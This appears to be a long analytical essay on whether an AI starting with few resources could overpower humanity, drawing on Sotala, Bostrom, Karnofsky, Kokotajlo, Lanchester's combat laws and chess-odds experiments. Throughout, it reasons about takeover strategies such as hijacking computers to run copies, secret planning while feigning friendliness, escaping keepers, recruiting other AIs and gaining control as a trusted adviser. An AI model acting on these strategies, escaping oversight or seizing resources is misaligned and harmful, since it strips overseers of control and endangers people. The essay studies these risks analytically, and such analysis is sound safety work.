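*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why clock speed is a misleading justification for such numbers, though people sometimes use it. A modern graphics chip ticks about a billion times a second, far faster than any neuron fires, but a useful step of computation involves many delays for reading memory, and a thought may take many steps. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.

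Even a mind that really did think a million times faster would have to wait for the physical world. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl published in 1967 for programs running on many processors, is the general rule behind Thorstad's point about the last tenth of a process. Let *f* be the share of a task's original time that goes on waiting, and suppose that the rest now runs *s* times faster. A task that used to take one unit of time now takes f + (1 − f)/s, so the gain is

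1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose a chemist needs ten years to develop a new battery. She spends nine of them thinking and calculating, and one waiting to see how prototypes age. A mind a million times faster would do the nine years of thinking in under five minutes, but it would still wait a year for the prototypes, so the whole project would go only ten times faster.

| Share of the task spent waiting | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
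|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 909 | 9,901 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Great speed therefore helps most on tasks that involve almost no waiting. An AI with its own copy of a program can search it for security flaws this way, because it can test each idea on its own machine. Building a chip factory involves much more waiting, so a fast AI with few resources would probably find it easier to steal what it needs than to produce it.

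The formula treats the waiting as fixed, but better planning can reduce it. If the chemist's year of waiting consists of five rounds of tests and a cleverer mind needs only one, *f* falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and the maximum gain rises from 10 to 50. Running the tests at the same time would also shorten the wait, but that requires more laboratories, which an agent with few resources doesn't have.

### Thousands of copies

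People take two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites estimates that American parents spend $216,000 to $252,000 on each child over the first 18 years. Copying a digital mind takes very little time, and the only cost is the hardware to run the copy.

Sotala estimates how many copies of itself an AI could run on hijacked computers. In 2012, the volunteer computing project Folding@home had about 290,000 active computers, which together performed around 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3.4 billion each. Sotala supposes that home computers become 100 times as powerful and that an AI hijacks 350,000 of them, the size of the largest criminal networks in the research he cites. If a mind needs 10^13 calculations a second, those computers could run about 12,000 copies.

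The number of stolen machines is a cautious guess, because it assumes that the AI is no better at stealing them than the best human criminals. The computing power that a mind needs is much less certain. Sotala cites estimates for an AI that include 10^11 and 10^14 calculations a second, at which the stolen machines could run 1.2 million or 1,200 copies respectively. For a detailed simulation of a human brain, he cites a minimum of 10^18, about eight times the power of all the stolen machines together.

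Speed and copies also use the same hardware. Machines that can run 12,000 minds at human speed can run at most about 12 at a thousand times human speed, so the two advantages can't be multiplied together. If the copies work day and night, 12,000 of them do as much work as about 50,000 people working a 40-hour week, which is the workforce of a large company but far smaller than that of a small country.

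The copies might cooperate much better than the company's staff, though. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1965 why large groups often fail to get what all their members want. Each member's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. Copies that share one goal and don't mind being deleted would not have this problem. They might also misunderstand each other less, and if designers can package skills as separate modules, one copy could learn a skill and give it to all the others. Sotala says this depends on how easily people or AIs can modify digital minds. Uploads, which are human minds transferred to computers, might cooperate no better than people.

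Copies also share their mistakes. Suppose 101 people each judge a question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies with the same information all make the same errors, their vote is still right only 60% of the time. Giving the copies different information or roles would help, but anyone who can deceive one copy has a good chance of deceiving the rest.

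Rivals can copy their own AIs too. Hanson, as summarised by Sotala, expects people to keep copying digital workers until a copy earns no more than the cost of its hardware. If he is right, the lasting profits go to whoever owns scarce hardware or land, and a small project owns little of either. Copying would still help a small project until someone else had a comparable AI.

### How far pure thought can go

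The best-known illustration of better thinking is Yudkowsky's (2008) short story *That Alien Message*, which imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that carries about four million bits over a month and a half. Another such message arrives ten years later, and then another. Scientists work out that the messages are pictures of a world with different physics, that slow and rather dim aliens are sending them, and that our universe is a simulation on the aliens' computer. Humanity pretends to be stupid, persuades the aliens to give it internet access, and sends instructions to their laboratories. An unsuspecting alien mixes some vials, which produce tiny machines that build better machines. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

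The humans in the story are an extreme case of an agent with few resources, since at first they control nothing in the aliens' world. But they have a whole civilisation of brilliant minds, and they think about 60 billion times faster than their captors. At Vinge's millionfold speed, three days would give them only about 8,000 years to think. Yudkowsky also chose to make the alien network trivial to break into and to have the vials work, so although the story explains his beliefs very clearly, it can't show that they are right.

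Yudkowsky also argues that human scientists learn far less from their data than is theoretically possible. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In theory, each additional bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one possibility in a million, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

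A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that most of those bits carry the same information or none of any use. An excellent camera in a dark room with its lens cap on is no better than a cheap one. Two falling apples accelerate in the same direction and don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. In fact, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. (titotal's figure for how far they would move in ten seconds is about ten times too small, but the correct distance, around a millionth of a millimetre, is also far too small for a webcam to see.)

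Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage that kept out draughts to measure the gravitational pull between objects. Astronomers needed measurements of Mercury's orbit to choose Einstein's theory over Newton's, and the orbit differed from Newton's prediction by only about a hundredth of a degree per century.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity, and titotal mostly argues against the stronger claim that it would find the theory fairly likely. But to build something, an AI has to know which of its many hypotheses is true, and for that it needs the right observations. titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more data than a few frames of video. It could read published experimental results, just as the humans in the story learn a great deal from the aliens' physics papers. The need for new experiments becomes a serious obstacle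 when the plan depends on untested technology, such as the tiny machines in the vials.

### Forecasts that break down

Some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows their laws perfectly. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially, so a tiny error in today's measurements eventually ruins the forecast. If the initial error is *e*, the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, and errors double every *d* days, then the forecast lasts for

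d × log₂(E/e) days

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days, and instruments a million times more accurate by about 40. Once the forecaster has the right laws and has done the calculations, more thinking won't improve the forecast, because the missing information has to come from measuring the atmosphere.

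Politics and war are probably unpredictable in some of the same ways, although nobody can write down their laws. A plan that depends on how thirty people will react to each other over six months could go wrong for reasons no planner could have foreseen.

An agent may not need long forecasts, however. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." An unstable system responds strongly to small pushes. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a hand will be leaning in a minute, but a child can keep it upright by moving her hand whenever it tips. A fast thinker is good at this because it can correct errors while they are still small. But it also has to be able to observe the system and act on it, and an AI with few resources may be unable to do either.

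### When a small edge is enough

Gwern's essay mainly replies to the claim that superhuman AI would achieve little because interesting problems get harder so quickly as they get larger. The writer Ramez Naam had argued this using results from computer science. For example, the number of possible routes through a list of cities grows so fast with each added city that a much better computer can find the shortest route through only a slightly longer list. Gwern answers that people rarely need the perfect solution. For instance, researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is less than 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one.

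He adds that a slightly better solution can bring a much larger reward. In 2016, the chess program Komodo had an Elo rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at about 2882. The difference gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game, counting a draw as half a win. If we treat that score as a 94% chance of winning each game, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

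Even a much smaller edge becomes decisive if the contest is long enough. A player with a 55% chance in each game wins 59% of best-of-five matches, 84% of best-of-101 matches and 99.9% of best-of-1,001 matches. Advantages can also multiply. If a project has ten stages and an AI does each 10% better, the result is about 2.6 times as good.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks small differences in ability can have only small effects. But a player who loses the first game of a chess match still gets to play the second, while an agent with few resources may not survive its first defeat.

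The standard mathematical model of this problem is called gambler's ruin. Two gamblers bet one coin per round until one of them has nothing left. If the first wins each round with probability *p*, loses with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, and starts with *i* of the *N* coins on the table, then as long as *p* and *q* differ, the chance that this gambler ends up with everything is

(1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

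Suppose there are 1,000 coins and the first gambler wins 55% of rounds. Starting with one coin, they have an 18% chance of winning them all, compared with 0.1% if the two were evenly matched. Starting with ten coins, they have an 87% chance. So a modest edge can overcome a huge difference in wealth if the poorer gambler can survive a few losses. The richer gambler could avoid this by insisting on larger bets. If the first bet is for all ten coins, the better gambler has a 45% chance of losing everything on that bet. An AI is in the same position if its keepers would shut it down after one failed attempt to escape.

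### Cleverness and power

All this assumes that better thinking helps an agent get what it wants from other people. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, doubts that it helps as much as AI researchers tend to think. He once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, and someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel says it would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, physicists don't run the world, and the most powerful people aren't especially intelligent.

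Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, without any single AI outthinking the world.

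Trevithick shows the difference between having ability and turning it into power. His invention was worth a fortune, but other people got most of the money. Sotala's paper avoids the confusion Patel describes by using a separate term, "optimization power", for an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals. That ability also depends on the agent's allies and resources, and a resource-weak AI starts with very little of either.

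One reply to Patel is that people are too alike for comparisons between them to tell us much. Intelligence may barely predict which human becomes president, but the difference in intelligence between humans and lions is a big part of why we keep lions in zoos. This reply is strong if the AI is already far more capable than people. It is less convincing for an AI that starts out weak, because that AI must first pass through the human range, where other people's trust and authority matter so much.

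A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of Patel's essay gave another answer. Human groups have to combine the talents of different people, so power goes to whoever can direct the group. An AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of its copies could work together on one plan. Patel had already accepted that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has, but he argued that developers train AIs on valuable tasks such as coding, which is not closely related to gaining power.

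An AI might also win trust in ways that no human candidate can, such as by talking privately with every voter in a country. But voters would still have to trust it, and they could change their minds. An AI that works through a firm or a politician has less persuading to do because its patron already has authority, though the patron can also dismiss it.

### A society as the opponent

Damien Sullivan used the Boeing 747 in 1998 to argue that an organisation can do what none of its members understands. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a much broader version of this argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the idea of a single machine mind that improves itself until it has godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, because human intelligence already belongs to groups. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what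 they did for the economy, and the whole system was more intelligent than he was. On this view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from language, writing and institutions that connected minds in new ways, and the next will come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

Sotala discusses a similar objection by Bach, who argued in 2010 that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would only give them more of the same power.

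Sotala replies that organisations lack several of a digital mind's advantages. Hiring more people lets a company do more things at once, but it doesn't make anyone think faster. Checks such as peer review can correct individual bias, but organisations also suffer from groupthink. They become less efficient as they grow, and small groups of members can divert them from their original goals.

The other reply is that copies of an AI can form a society too, and Evans and colleagues supply some of the evidence. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different points of view as they work on a problem, and that this makes them more accurate on hard tasks. They also describe agents that split into copies, give each copy part of a task and then recombine the results. Their argument counts against the idea of a single AI genius working alone, but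 it doesn't rule out a single project overtaking everyone else, because one project could own a whole society of this kind.

Such a society would still start out very small. The 12,000 copies running on stolen computers in Sotala's example would do the work of about 50,000 people, in a world of eight billion. The copies would also be less varied than a human population, and Evans and colleagues think good reasoning depends on a variety of perspectives. The rest of the world could also use its own AI agents.

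But eight billion people don't defend themselves as one agent. Security against a dangerous AI is a shared good of the kind Olson described, because everybody benefits whether or not they contributed. A software company saves money by leaving a flaw unfixed, but if an AI later uses that flaw to steal computing power, most of the damage falls on other people.

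## How an outnumbered side can win, in strategic theory

During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, and M. Osipov, writing in a Russian military journal, independently worked out how much better a small army must be to beat a large one. In their equations, each side's losses depend on the size and skill of the other. The equations also help to show what a small AI project would need.

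### Lanchester's laws

Suppose Red has *A* soldiers, each of whom puts α enemies out of action per hour, and Blue has *B* soldiers, each of whom puts β enemies out of action. If everyone can shoot at everyone on the other side, then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives αA·dA = βB·dB, so αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. Red wins if it is positive, and Blue wins if it is negative. This is Lanchester's *square law*, under which a force's strength is its effectiveness per soldier times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a bigger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

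A side outnumbered 10 to 1 therefore needs slightly more than 100 times the effectiveness per soldier to win, since exactly 100 times would leave nobody standing on either side. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) likewise states that a force facing twice its numbers needs more than four times the effectiveness.

Under the *linear law*, strength is effectiveness times numbers, so the same side needs only 10 times the effectiveness. This law applies when extra soldiers can't all join in, as when spearmen meet in a narrow pass and most wait behind the front rank. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also applies a linear law to indirect fire, where guns shell an area without aiming at individual targets. A bigger force offers more targets, which cancels part of its advantage.

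The small side also needs only 10 times the effectiveness under the square law if it fights the ten enemy units one at a time. The ten units have a strength of 10² = 100 when they fight together, but only 10 × 1² = 10 when they fight separately.

| How the ten units fight | Effectiveness a single unit needs under the square law | Under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 100 times | 10 times |
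| In two groups of five | 50 times | 10 times |
| In five groups of two | 20 times | 10 times |
| One at a time | 10 times | 10 times |

### Surprise, allies, patience and the choice of contest

Under the square law, a surprise attack that disables five of the ten units before they can reply lowers the effectiveness the single unit needs from 100 times that of each opponent to 25 times. Allies help even more if they come from the other side. If four of the ten units change sides and fight as well as the unit they join, the battle is five against six, and each unit on the smaller side needs to be only 1.44 times as effective as each opponent.

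Waiting helps a side that is growing faster than its opponent. If the single unit waits until it has become five, while the ten remain ten, it needs only four times the effectiveness. Waiting is the natural strategy for an initially weak agent, but a poor one for an agent that is weak overall and relies on exploiting one flaw in its opponent, because the opponent may fix it.

In some contests, outnumbering the opponent hardly helps. A thousand ordinary runners can't beat a champion over 100 metres, because their speeds can't be combined. Numbers can even become a weakness. If ten thousand computers run the same faulty program, anyone who finds the flaw may be able to get into all of them.

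Lanchester's laws leave out most of this, along with terrain, morale, reinforcements and chance, and they assume that both sides know they are fighting. How well they fit depends on the battle. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that the square law fits the records of Iwo Jima with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The linear law also fits fairly well, at 0.90, so even this battle doesn't separate the two laws sharply. The basic laws fail for Kursk, where each side's effectiveness kept changing, probably because of terrain and tactics.

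The factor of 100 is therefore not a prediction about AI. An AI may also be able to restore a lost copy from a backup, which an army cannot do with a soldier. But the comparison between 100 and 10 shows how much a small agent gains if its opponents fail to act together. A side with fewer and less effective units loses an open fight under either law, so it has to find a way to win without one.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

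Bostrom's argument is about an agent that becomes too capable for its rivals' numbers to protect them. Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, that an agent with a decisive strategic advantage could form a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

Whether a project gets this far depends on the gap between it and the next project. Past leading projects were typically a few months to a few years ahead. The advantage this gives depends on the speed of the takeoff. A six-month lead makes a project 64 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every month, as in the earlier example, but only 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every year. Leaks shrink the gap, and so does a government that seizes the leading project. Bostrom thinks the winning project could be small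 if most of the necessary insights are already public and a small team can supply the rest. Governments would also find it harder to spot a small project that had been secret from the beginning.

*Superintelligence 8*, the guide to the next chapter, describes the takeover in four phases. In the first two, a seed AI is built and goes through an intelligence explosion. In the third, the AI plans in secret, pretends to be friendly and escapes if it has to. In the fourth, it acts openly. Bostrom says an agent has a "superpower", in hacking or economic production for instance, only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. This partly answers Sullivan's point about the Boeing 747, because Bostrom compares the agent with the whole of civilisation rather than with one clever person.

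Bostrom's agent can start out both initially weak and resource-weak, but it is no longer weak when it acts openly.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's guide, doubts that a small group could get so far ahead, because new technologies usually spread and a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than everyone else combined unless the lead is enormous. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times its original productivity, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

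A commenter objected that a project doesn't need half the world economy, and might only need to control the most important armies or steal wealth faster than other people create it. Christiano answered that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its own assets confiscated than to steal the world's without serious consequences. He made an exception for a sudden and unexpected jump in ability, which he thought unlikely. Such a jump is Bostrom's main scenario, so the two disagree mostly about how probable it is.

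### The precedent of the atomic bomb

The closest historical parallel to a decisive strategic advantage is probably the early Cold War. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes a period from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers and others argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up, but the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence with this monopoly and argues that whoever gets superintelligence first will have a strong incentive to use it.

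The American nuclear monopoly shows that a technological lead can be very large and still go unused. It also didn't last, partly because Soviet spies passed on information from the American project. But the monopoly is weak evidence about agents with few resources, because the country that held it was the richest in the world. Grace notes that although the United States might have been able to use it to dominate the world, any small group within the project would have found it hard to do so.

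Pimpale also thinks the advantage is decisive only if its holder would plausibly be willing to use it. A democratic government would refuse some actions that a terrorist group would accept, so the same weapon could be decisive for the group and useless to the government. An AI might not have the scruples that restrained American presidents, though it would not have the air force they commanded.

### Enough to cause a catastrophe

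An AI could do enormous harm without being able to rule the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines a *major strategic advantage* as enough technological and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people.

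To get a major strategic advantage, an AI needs only what Sotala calls *crucial capabilities*, such as skill at manipulating people or attacking computer systems. It could be worse than people at most other things. How good it must be depends on the defences at the time, so an attack that would be catastrophic one year might fail the next. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, which the post summarises, argues that these capabilities could appear anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence.

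Bostrom's agent waits until it is confident of winning, but Sotala explains why an agent with rivals might act sooner. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of a successful takeover today and would have a 40% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that another AI will act first and ruin its plans. If it waits, its chance of success is 10% of 40%, or 4%, so it does slightly better by acting now, even though it will almost certainly fail. Sotala calls one such scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which several systems attack at poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Some of these systems might aim only for enough independence to survive a takeover by a stronger AI.

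Sotala's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or an AI that is strong overall, so it is easier to defend than Bostrom's, but it also proves less. An arsonist who burns down a city has outmatched the fire brigade only at starting fires, and he doesn't run the city afterwards. Sotala's scenario is a good reason to worry about an AI that remains inferior to people, but it doesn't show that such an AI could take their place.

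Sotala also points out that the AI may not have to escape. Its owners might put it in charge of a large company to keep up with competitors. Or it might officially only give advice, but be right so often that no manager dares to ignore it. An AI like this can use the company's resources, so in practice it is not weak in resources.

### A slow takeoff and a lead that shrinks

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a "soft takeoff", in which AI progress is gradual and widespread. He had in mind something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that at any time since industrialisation began, a country with technology 30 years ahead of all others could probably have conquered them. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.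 Leads of that length are fairly common, and a company can guard its secrets better than a country can.

He later found a serious mistake in this. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the rest of the field discovers 100 ideas a year and the leading project has 300 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the field discovers 1,000 ideas a year, and a lead of 300 ideas is less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas.

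If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. A project that makes all its own discoveries keeps its lead in time in the same way. But if 90% of its progress comes from public discoveries, that lead shrinks, as the gap in time between the cars would if a strong wind pushed them both. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

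He still believes that such a lead would be enough and that leads of this length are common at the start. He also thinks a single company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. The company could gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it, and the company's own AIs might already control the company. So his case for a small winner now depends more on influence within a large organisation than on a technological lead.

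Kokotajlo's company has fewer resources than the rest of the world, but it isn't weaker overall, and it starts with a lead that it has to keep. His correction makes success look less likely for a project that starts behind, because faster progress everywhere makes even the leader's position harder to keep.

### Many ordinary minds

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky tries to show that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He supposes that a developer builds an AI that can do roughly anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for roughly 300 million copies to work for a year each.

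This would be about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more machines and find cheaper ways to run themselves, which could increase their number to billions. He asks the reader to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People would be right to worry, even if nobody on that planet was a genius.

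The developer he describes owns one of the largest collections of computers in the world before its AI does anything hostile. The number of copies depends heavily on how much more computing power training takes than running, and he uses a rough forecast for an AI built around 2036. But the basic argument holds with far fewer copies, because they would not have to fight right away. At 300 million against five billion workers, they would be outnumbered about 17 to 1. Under the square law, they would lose an open fight badly if each copy were only as effective as one person. They would need time to multiply before people treated them as an enemy.

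Karnofsky does describe a version that starts small. If people run very few AIs and leave most of the world's computers free, a single AI that got loose could use those computers to copy itself. That AI would start with few resources but, unlike a seed AI, would already have human-level ability.

### If the defenders have AI too

Christiano's reply to Bostrom implies that a small group's rivals will usually have similar AI. If they do, a small project again faces the problems of leaked methods and scarce hardware discussed earlier. This is a strong objection to the idea that a single small group could win, and it explains why Kokotajlo's argument had to rely so heavily on secrecy.

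It is weaker against Karnofsky's argument. He assumes that AIs in different companies share an interest in defeating people and are willing to coordinate. If so, giving every defender an AI gives the attackers more allies. This is the case in which four of the ten units change sides. His argument depends heavily on that assumption, but two AIs that both disagree with their owners might disagree with each other just as much, and an AI that reports another's plot could be rewarded for it. Karnofsky leaves the question of why AIs would attack to other essays, so he shows how dangerous cooperation among them would be but not how likely it is.

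### Warnings and coalitions

An AI that acts too early may give people a warning, as the break-ins of 2026 did (described in a later section). Suppose each takeover attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance that people notice and permanently stop the AI. If neither happens, the AI can try again. Its chance of ever succeeding is 2/52, or about 4%. If people notice and stop only 2% of attempts, that chance rises to 50%.

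Stopping one AI is not enough if others follow. If 50 AIs each have an independent 4% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%, unless people improve their defences after the early failures. Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares the AIs to people in a revolution, who mostly keep quiet until they see a chance to win together and then start fighting. His comparison is reasonable for a large population of AIs that people already depend on. It fits a small project less well, because the project has fewer copies to hide among and stopping it would disrupt the world much less.

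Once a threat is visible, its opponents can combine. Christiano expects coalitions to share technology until only a handful of competing factions remain. Under the square law, ten defenders who fight together are ten times as strong as the same ten fighting separately, so a small attacker has reason to keep them apart. Coalitions can also act before anyone has a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Pimpale cites, argues that a country that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has a strong incentive to sabotage the rival's AI project first. Pimpale notes that these projects are currently quite vulnerable.

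Threatening to retaliate works less well against an agent with few possessions. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that powerful states can deter each other but that nobody can reliably deter non-state actors. A country has cities and an economy to lose, while a rogue AI with a few rented machines may have nothing to threaten except its own existence. This gives the weaker side an advantage, but its opponents can still look for its machines and switch them off, and it has few to spare.

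### Depending on the enemy's power stations

An AI that runs on other people's computers can't fight those people openly. Unlike a human rebel army, which can grow its own food, it needs them to generate electricity, replace broken parts and make new chips. If it killed them all tomorrow, its computers would stop soon afterwards.

Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AIs would find somewhere safe to run, perhaps with help from human allies. The AIs would also depend less on people once they had been given control of many robots, factories and weapons. This argument is plausible for a world that already relies heavily on AI, but it doesn't apply to a small AI at the beginning, when its owner can still unplug it without much loss.

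Humans can also depend on the AI. A company that can't operate without its AI will hesitate to switch it off, which is why Sotala's adviser can gain control while officially remaining confined. So this objection is much stronger against an early open war than against a gradual shift of power. It also doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't mind being destroyed along with its opponents, which is one reason Sotala treats catastrophe and takeover separately.

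### Good engineers and bad strategists

All the routes that avoid an early open fight require judgement. The agent has to know whom to trust, when to wait and how people will react over months or years. Lee (2024) argues in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* that the first general AI might lack this ability. Developers can train an AI on tasks whose results they can check, but to find out whether a long-term strategy is wise, they would have to let the AI choose one and then wait years. Human judgement, by contrast, had hundreds of thousands of years to evolve, while there was little selection pressure for skill at designing jet aircraft.

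In a comment on the post, Seth Herd objects that even people learn wisdom mainly from stories about others' successes and failures, rather than from their own long experiments, and that an AI can read far more such stories. Lee replies that the stories are a biased sample, because people repeat surprising events and leave out details that contradict their beliefs. He also doubts that reading more stories helps much after a while, since many people know a lot of history and still have poor judgement.

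Lee thinks such an AI would be easier to control than one that was superhuman at everything. An AI that is brilliant at engineering but bad at planning is also more likely to act too soon, while its owners can still stop it. But Lee doesn't conclude that it would be safe. It might make up for weak intuition by thinking much longer, or build a second AI that is a better strategist. If its engineering were good enough to produce machines that copy themselves, even a chatbot's grasp of strategy might be enough to take over the world.

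Lee's argument is weakest where strategies can be tested quickly. A program can play millions of complete games and find out each time whether its plan worked, so it can learn to sacrifice a piece now for an advantage thirty moves later. Real politics can't be practiced this way, and its rules can change halfway through.

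## Chess games where the stronger player starts with fewer pieces

Chess allows a direct test of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. A strong player can give a weaker one *odds* by starting the game without a piece. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king. If the stronger player removes pieces until the two win equally often, the missing pieces offset the difference in skill between the players.

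Elo ratings put a number on that difference. A player's expected score per game, with a draw again counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − own)/400))

where *opponent* and *own* are the two ratings. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a player rated 200 points below the opponent expects 0.24.

In the best-known experiment, described in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the amateur titotal is rated about 1100 and the chess program Stockfish 14 about 3549. For that difference of 2,449 points, the formula gives titotal an expected score of about 1 in 1.3 million. Nobody has played enough games to check a figure like that, and titotal suspects the real chance is even lower.

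### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten, and titotal didn't find it very hard to win them. Without its two bishops, it lost two games out of four. Rook odds were much harder. titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to get a win. At knight odds, titotal lost every time.

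titotal's method at queen odds was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible. At the start, titotal had 39 points against 30, or 30% more. Once both sides have traded all their knights and bishops, the count is 27 against 18, or 50% more. If they trade all the rooks as well, it is 17 against 8, which is more than double. Each equal trade therefore makes the smaller side relatively weaker, and also leaves it with fewer pieces for setting traps.

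By the usual count, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in a corner and often does little until late in the game. So titotal was in effect playing the opening with equal material. Extra resources don't protect an agent until it can use them, and Stockfish usually won back most of the difference before the extra rook came into play.

The formula can also be turned round to convert a score into a difference in rating:

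difference = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score))

With an extra queen, titotal scored 90% against Stockfish, which corresponds to a rating advantage of 382 points. A player would need a rating of about 3930 to do as well with equal pieces. With an extra rook, titotal won one game in 50, and a 2% score corresponds to a rating of about 2870. By this measure, the rook raised an amateur to about Magnus Carlsen's level. titotal's own estimate was 2750, which fits a score of 1%.

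titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight don't matter because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that an amateur can beat one if the difference in resources is large enough. That is correct, but it leaves open how large the difference has to be, and Stockfish turned out to be a poor program for finding out.

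### How much a missing piece costs

An extra piece helps a skilled player more than a beginner. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has played many odds games against his students. Kaufman thinks an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster, about 600 when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 when that player is an average eight-year-old. Beginners often lose whole pieces by accident, so one extra knight rarely decides their games.

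In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, a 2022 preprint without peer review, Hintze tried to measure this by having Stockfish play against itself. He used 20 search depths, from one move ahead to 20, and 21 starting positions, from a full set of pieces to one without a queen, bishop and knight. He treated each of the 420 combinations as a separate player, and each played every other one 18 times. He used the results to simulate tournaments of ten million games, calculated a rating for each player, and adjusted the ratings to fit a realistic scale.

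Hintze also found that the effect of a missing piece depends on the player's strength, but mostly in the opposite direction. Programs that searched only a few moves ahead lost more rating points from a missing piece than those that searched deeply. He suggests this is partly because deep searchers draw more of their games.

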